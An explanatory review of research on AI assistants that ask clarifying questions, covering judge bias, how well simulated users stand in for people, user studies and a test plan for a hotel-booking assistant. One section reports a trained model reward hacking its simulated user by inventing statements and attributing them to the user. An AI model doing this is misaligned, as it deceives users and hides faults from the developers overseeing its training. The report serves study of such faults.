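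Stopping at the first answer that passes also makes the task easier than real use, where no judge tells the assistant when it has asked enough. Each extra try gives the judge another chance to pass a bad answer by mistake. If it wrongly passed one bad answer in twenty, an assistant that gave ten bad answers would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once. Three Claude models checked GPT-4o's work as the judge and, by majority vote, found that it had followed its instructions in only 74% of conversations.

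Judge models may also favour answers from their own model family. *UXBench* (2026), a test of how useful people find AI assistants, reports that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked answers from their own families in 75% to 84% of direct comparisons, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in only 10.6% to 41.2%. An assistant's score could therefore be too high or too low if the judge comes from the same family.

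### Newer tests

All of those models are now old, and current ones may ask better questions when instructed to. Without being told to, they still rarely ask. In November 2026, Zhang, Bao and colleagues, in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, gave real but incomplete requests to seven models, ranging from one with 8 billion parameters to the most advanced available. The models asked a follow-up question in response to fewer than 11% of the requests. Not asking wasn't always a mistake, since a good guess with a stated assumption can be better than a question.

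Zhang and colleagues also built a test called VagueBench. They take a request, label what the user wants and the details that go with it, and then delete some of the clues to make two vaguer versions. Because they know what they removed, they can check whether a model asks a question and whether it asks about the missing information.

*AcCoRD*, from August 2026, adds situations that a fixed hidden profile leaves out. Some simulated users have preferences that can't all be met, so the agent has to negotiate. Others have a preference that becomes relevant only partway through the task. Every model had considerable room for improvement. Agents negotiated poorly and often failed to recognise that a new preference had become relevant. Telling agents to reason about their uncertainty did not improve the results or noticeably change what they did.

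### How well simulated users stand in for people

These scores assume that a language model answers questions roughly as a person would. Li and colleagues checked this by repeating the GATE experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. For articles, GPT-4 played people from short biographies, such as a junior surgeon who runs marathons. For email addresses, it followed a pattern written in code. For the bread question, it received instructions to adopt a moral theory, such as "You subscribe to a Kantian code of ethics."

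For articles and email addresses, but not for the question about stealing bread, the methods that worked best with simulated people also tended to work best with real ones. The real participants didn't reason about the bread question from a single theory. One accepted stealing bread to feed a family but objected to stealing it to get back at the company that made it. Describing the simulated people in more detail than "Kantian" might have worked better, so this is only weak evidence that models can't simulate moral views. The matches for articles and email addresses are also weak evidence, because each subject had only a few methods to compare.

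Two larger comparisons in 2026 used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks such as helping a user with an order. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in similar styles, and showed little of the frustration or ambiguity of real users. Agents succeeded more often with simulated users than with people, and the simulated users also gave more positive feedback. Tedious questions would therefore do little to lower an assistant's score in such a test, even if they would make real users leave.

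*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that played the user changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, so a smaller difference between two published results may come from the simulators rather than the agents. Simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks but too bad on hard ones, so a team can't correct the score by subtracting a fixed amount. Simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A product tested only on simulated users could therefore work less well for those groups without anyone noticing.

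One response is to make the simulated user less realistic but more controlled. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), the simulated user can state only preferences from a fixed list. If the agent asks about anything else, it replies "Please proceed with your best judgment". This stops the simulator from inventing preferences or revealing too much, and makes comparisons between agents fairer, but it can't measure how many questions a real person would tolerate.

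Researchers can also judge user simulators by the assistants trained on them. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes training one assistant on each simulator and letting people choose between the assistants. This is a more useful test than asking whether a simulated user sounds human, since a simulator could sound convincing and still reward bad questions. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) instead compares the whole range of behaviour in real and simulated users. Each simulated user might be believable even if the set as a whole lacks the impatient or confused people who cause an assistant the most trouble.

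### A model that exploited its simulator

Training makes these faults more serious, because a model can learn to exploit them. Bose and colleagues trained one version of their questioner with a cooperative simulated user that added a sentence or two of explanation to each answer. The trained model began to invent statements and attribute them to the user.

In one case, the simulated user was a violin maker from Kraków who wanted help with a medical exam question about a child. He liked to see symptoms grouped into patterns and to take in information at his own pace. The model opened by telling him that he had mentioned a preference about "social learning energy". It then claimed that he had mentioned four other things, including that he knew about complications from blood transfusions. He had said none of this. A real person would probably have objected, but the simulated user answered as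 if each claim were true, with replies such as "I'm not sure, whatever you think is best."

Bose and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the score was meant to encourage. It is unclear how much this raised the model's score here, since four of the five replies contained nothing useful and the model never found either preference. But the simulated user's polite replies hid the problem during training. For their main results, Bose and colleagues switched to a simulated user that gave minimal answers.

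Minimal answers did not solve every problem. Another version, which had no list of criteria, opened every conversation examined by asking how the user wanted information presented. A developer can catch both faults by reading transcripts. It would also help to tell the simulated user to correct false statements, and to include some on purpose to check that it does.

### Studies with people

In Tix's (2024) study, *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models*, 65 people requested 71 short documents, including a letter to the parents of a school robotics club and a divorce letter for a cat. An AI model asked three questions about each request, then wrote one document using the answers and another from the original request alone. People saw the two documents side by side in random order.

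Users preferred the document based on their answers in 41 cases and the other in 25, with no preference in five. In the 36 cases where they then asked for changes, they preferred the revised document based on their answers by 18 to 13, which was no longer statistically significant. The smaller sample explains much of this, because the share preferring that document, among cases with a preference, fell only from 62% to 58%. But users judged it more useful by 40 to 22 before the changes and by only 13 to 12 afterward. Asking questions at the start may help users little if they are going to revise the document anyway.

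The comparison was not entirely fair. The model also had instructions to include "creative original insights" when it wrote from the answers, but not when it wrote the other document. Some of the preference may have come from that instruction.

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes four studies at Google in which people asked about their own health. In the first, eight of ten people preferred an AI that asked at least four questions before answering over one that answered immediately. One participant, who had an itchy torso, said the AI that asked questions first was more like talking to a doctor.

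In the second study, by contrast, the AI gave longer answers with questions scattered through the text, and only one of ten people answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". Counting the questions asked would not have revealed this. In the third study, Sayres and colleagues put the answer in a separate column, so that only the questions appeared in the conversation.

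In the final study, which used this layout, 130 people each talked to the new AI, Wayfinding AI, and to ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order and without knowing which was which. Wayfinding AI asked clarifying questions in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for Gemini. People found Wayfinding AI more helpful and better suited to their situation, and they found its questions more relevant. But when they compared the two directly, they had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency, progress towards their goal, or which AI they would use next time.

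Sayres and colleagues did not measure whether people understood their condition better, made better decisions or became healthier. They compared the AIs on the relevance of their questions, a measure on which the AI that asks questions is almost certain to win. Because Wayfinding AI differed from Gemini in both layout and training, the study can't show how much each contributed. It does show that people will answer several questions about something that matters to them. Conversations about the cause of a symptom averaged 5.0 turns with Wayfinding AI and 3.3 with Gemini. Conversations about other health questions were not longer with Wayfinding AI.

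### Questions that made people check less

In *Is That Clear?* (November 2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues tested what happens when the user reads the reply that follows the questions. They recruited 180 people online and gave each three of six everyday decisions: choosing earbuds, installing a smart lock, visiting New York, renting a flat, buying a car and arranging a group dinner.

Each decision had three parts, and each part had a firm requirement and an open preference. In one part of the smart-lock task, the lock had to be installed within a week, and the participant could prefer to install it personally or have someone else do it. Half the participants answered two questions, about two of the three parts, before the assistant replied, and the other half got a reply straight away. Each question offered two options and gave an advantage and a disadvantage of each.

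Every reply had three paragraphs, one for each part, which Zheng and colleagues had prepared in advance. If the assistant had asked about a part, the paragraph matched the participant's answer. Otherwise, a program picked one of the two options at random. Each person saw three replies, of which one was correct and the other two each broke one firm requirement. For example, a reply might respect someone's wish to install the lock themselves but recommend one that would take two weeks to arrive. The list of requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the error by comparing the list with the reply.

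These errors were meant to be the easier kind to spot. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement, but only one found a factual error that contradicted a linked source.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time reviewing the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Time on the page where they accepted it or asked for changes | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| All replies accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
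| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Replies with an error accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Confidence in using the reply unchanged (0 to 100) | 61 | 68 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All these differences were statistically significant. People who had answered questions also felt the assistant understood them better, but their general trust in it was not significantly higher, so a survey about trust would not have detected the change in how carefully they read.

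People missed errors more often in the parts they had discussed with the assistant. Among those who had answered questions, 60% accepted a reply with an error in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. They described the error in a written request 23% of the time in the first case and 37% in the second. People may consider a part settled once the assistant has asked about it and followed their answer. But those parts also matched the person's taste, while the others matched it only by chance, and people may read a paragraph more quickly when it suits them. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these explanations. A third group that received equally personal replies without answering questions first would help.

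Some of the extra acceptance was deserved. People who had answered questions asked for changes to suit their taste in 11% of cases, compared with 19% for the others. They had a lower standard for accepting any reply, but they distinguished correct replies from faulty ones about as well as the others did, with a gap of 24 percentage points compared with 22.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant makes mistakes and how much harm they do. At these rates, if ten replies in every hundred contained an error, asking questions would lead people to accept about 13 more correct replies and one more faulty one. If half the replies contained an error, people would accept about seven more of each. A faulty reply may do much more harm to someone signing a lease than to someone choosing earbuds.

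The participants were not buying or renting anything, and Zheng and colleagues gave them their requirements. People probably check more carefully when their own money is at stake. The overall differences in how often people noticed or named the error were not statistically significant, so the evidence that people checked less is stronger than the evidence that they were worse at detecting the error. Still, a developer who measured only satisfaction would have recorded an improvement and missed the extra errors that people accepted.

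### A test plan for a small team

A three-person team running a hotel-booking assistant could find out in a few weeks whether the assistant's questions are worth keeping.

The team collects about 30 real requests and lists each one's firm requirements, such as dates, a price limit or step-free access, in a form that a program can check. It also decides in advance what result would justify keeping the questions.

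The team can test whether the questions helped by comparing three versions of the agent. The first recommends a hotel immediately, based on what earlier guests usually wanted. The second asks everyone the same two questions, and the third chooses up to two questions for each guest. All three should use the same model, layout and instructions for writing the recommendation, which avoids the problem in Tix's study. If the fixed questions do as well as the chosen ones, the team doesn't need to choose questions for each guest.

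To find faults, the team runs each version with two user simulators from different companies. Some simulated guests should have no preference, some should want something that isn't among the options, and some should give short or irritable replies. Someone then reads at least 50 conversations, looking for invented statements, repeated questions and preferences the assistant learned and then ignored. The team should not treat the scores as a forecast of how real people will respond.

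**Comparing the results with real people.** The team recruits 135 people who are planning a trip. Each person makes a request, answers the assistant's questions, and then chooses between two hotels, one selected using the answers and one selected without them. The hotels appear in random order, and people don't know which is which. If the questions made no difference, there would be only about a 2% chance that 80 or more people would pick the hotel based on their answers. If the true share picking that hotel were 62%, as in Tix's study, the chance would be a little over 75%. Each person also chooses between several pairs of hotels that the assistant hasn't mentioned, so the team can check whether the answers improved the assistant's predictions.

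The program measures effort by logging how long people spent on the questions, how many words they read and typed, and how many people left partway through. The results need to include those who left, because excluding them would make a tiresome assistant look better.

**A program can check the firm requirements.** A study would need about 230 people in each group, each judging one faulty reply, to detect a rise in accepted errors as large as the one Zheng and colleagues found. A small team probably can't run a study that large. It can instead have a program compare every recommendation with the guest's requirements before anyone sees it, with particular care over the parts the assistant asked about. The team can also show the guest what the program checked and what it didn't.

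The team checks separately whether the questions help people who liked the most popular hotel and people who didn't. If the questions help only the second group, the assistant could recommend the popular hotel first and ask its questions when someone turns it down.

A week after their trip, guests say whether they would book the same hotel again and what they wish the assistant had asked. If several mention the same thing, the team can add a question about it and repeat the comparison with new people.
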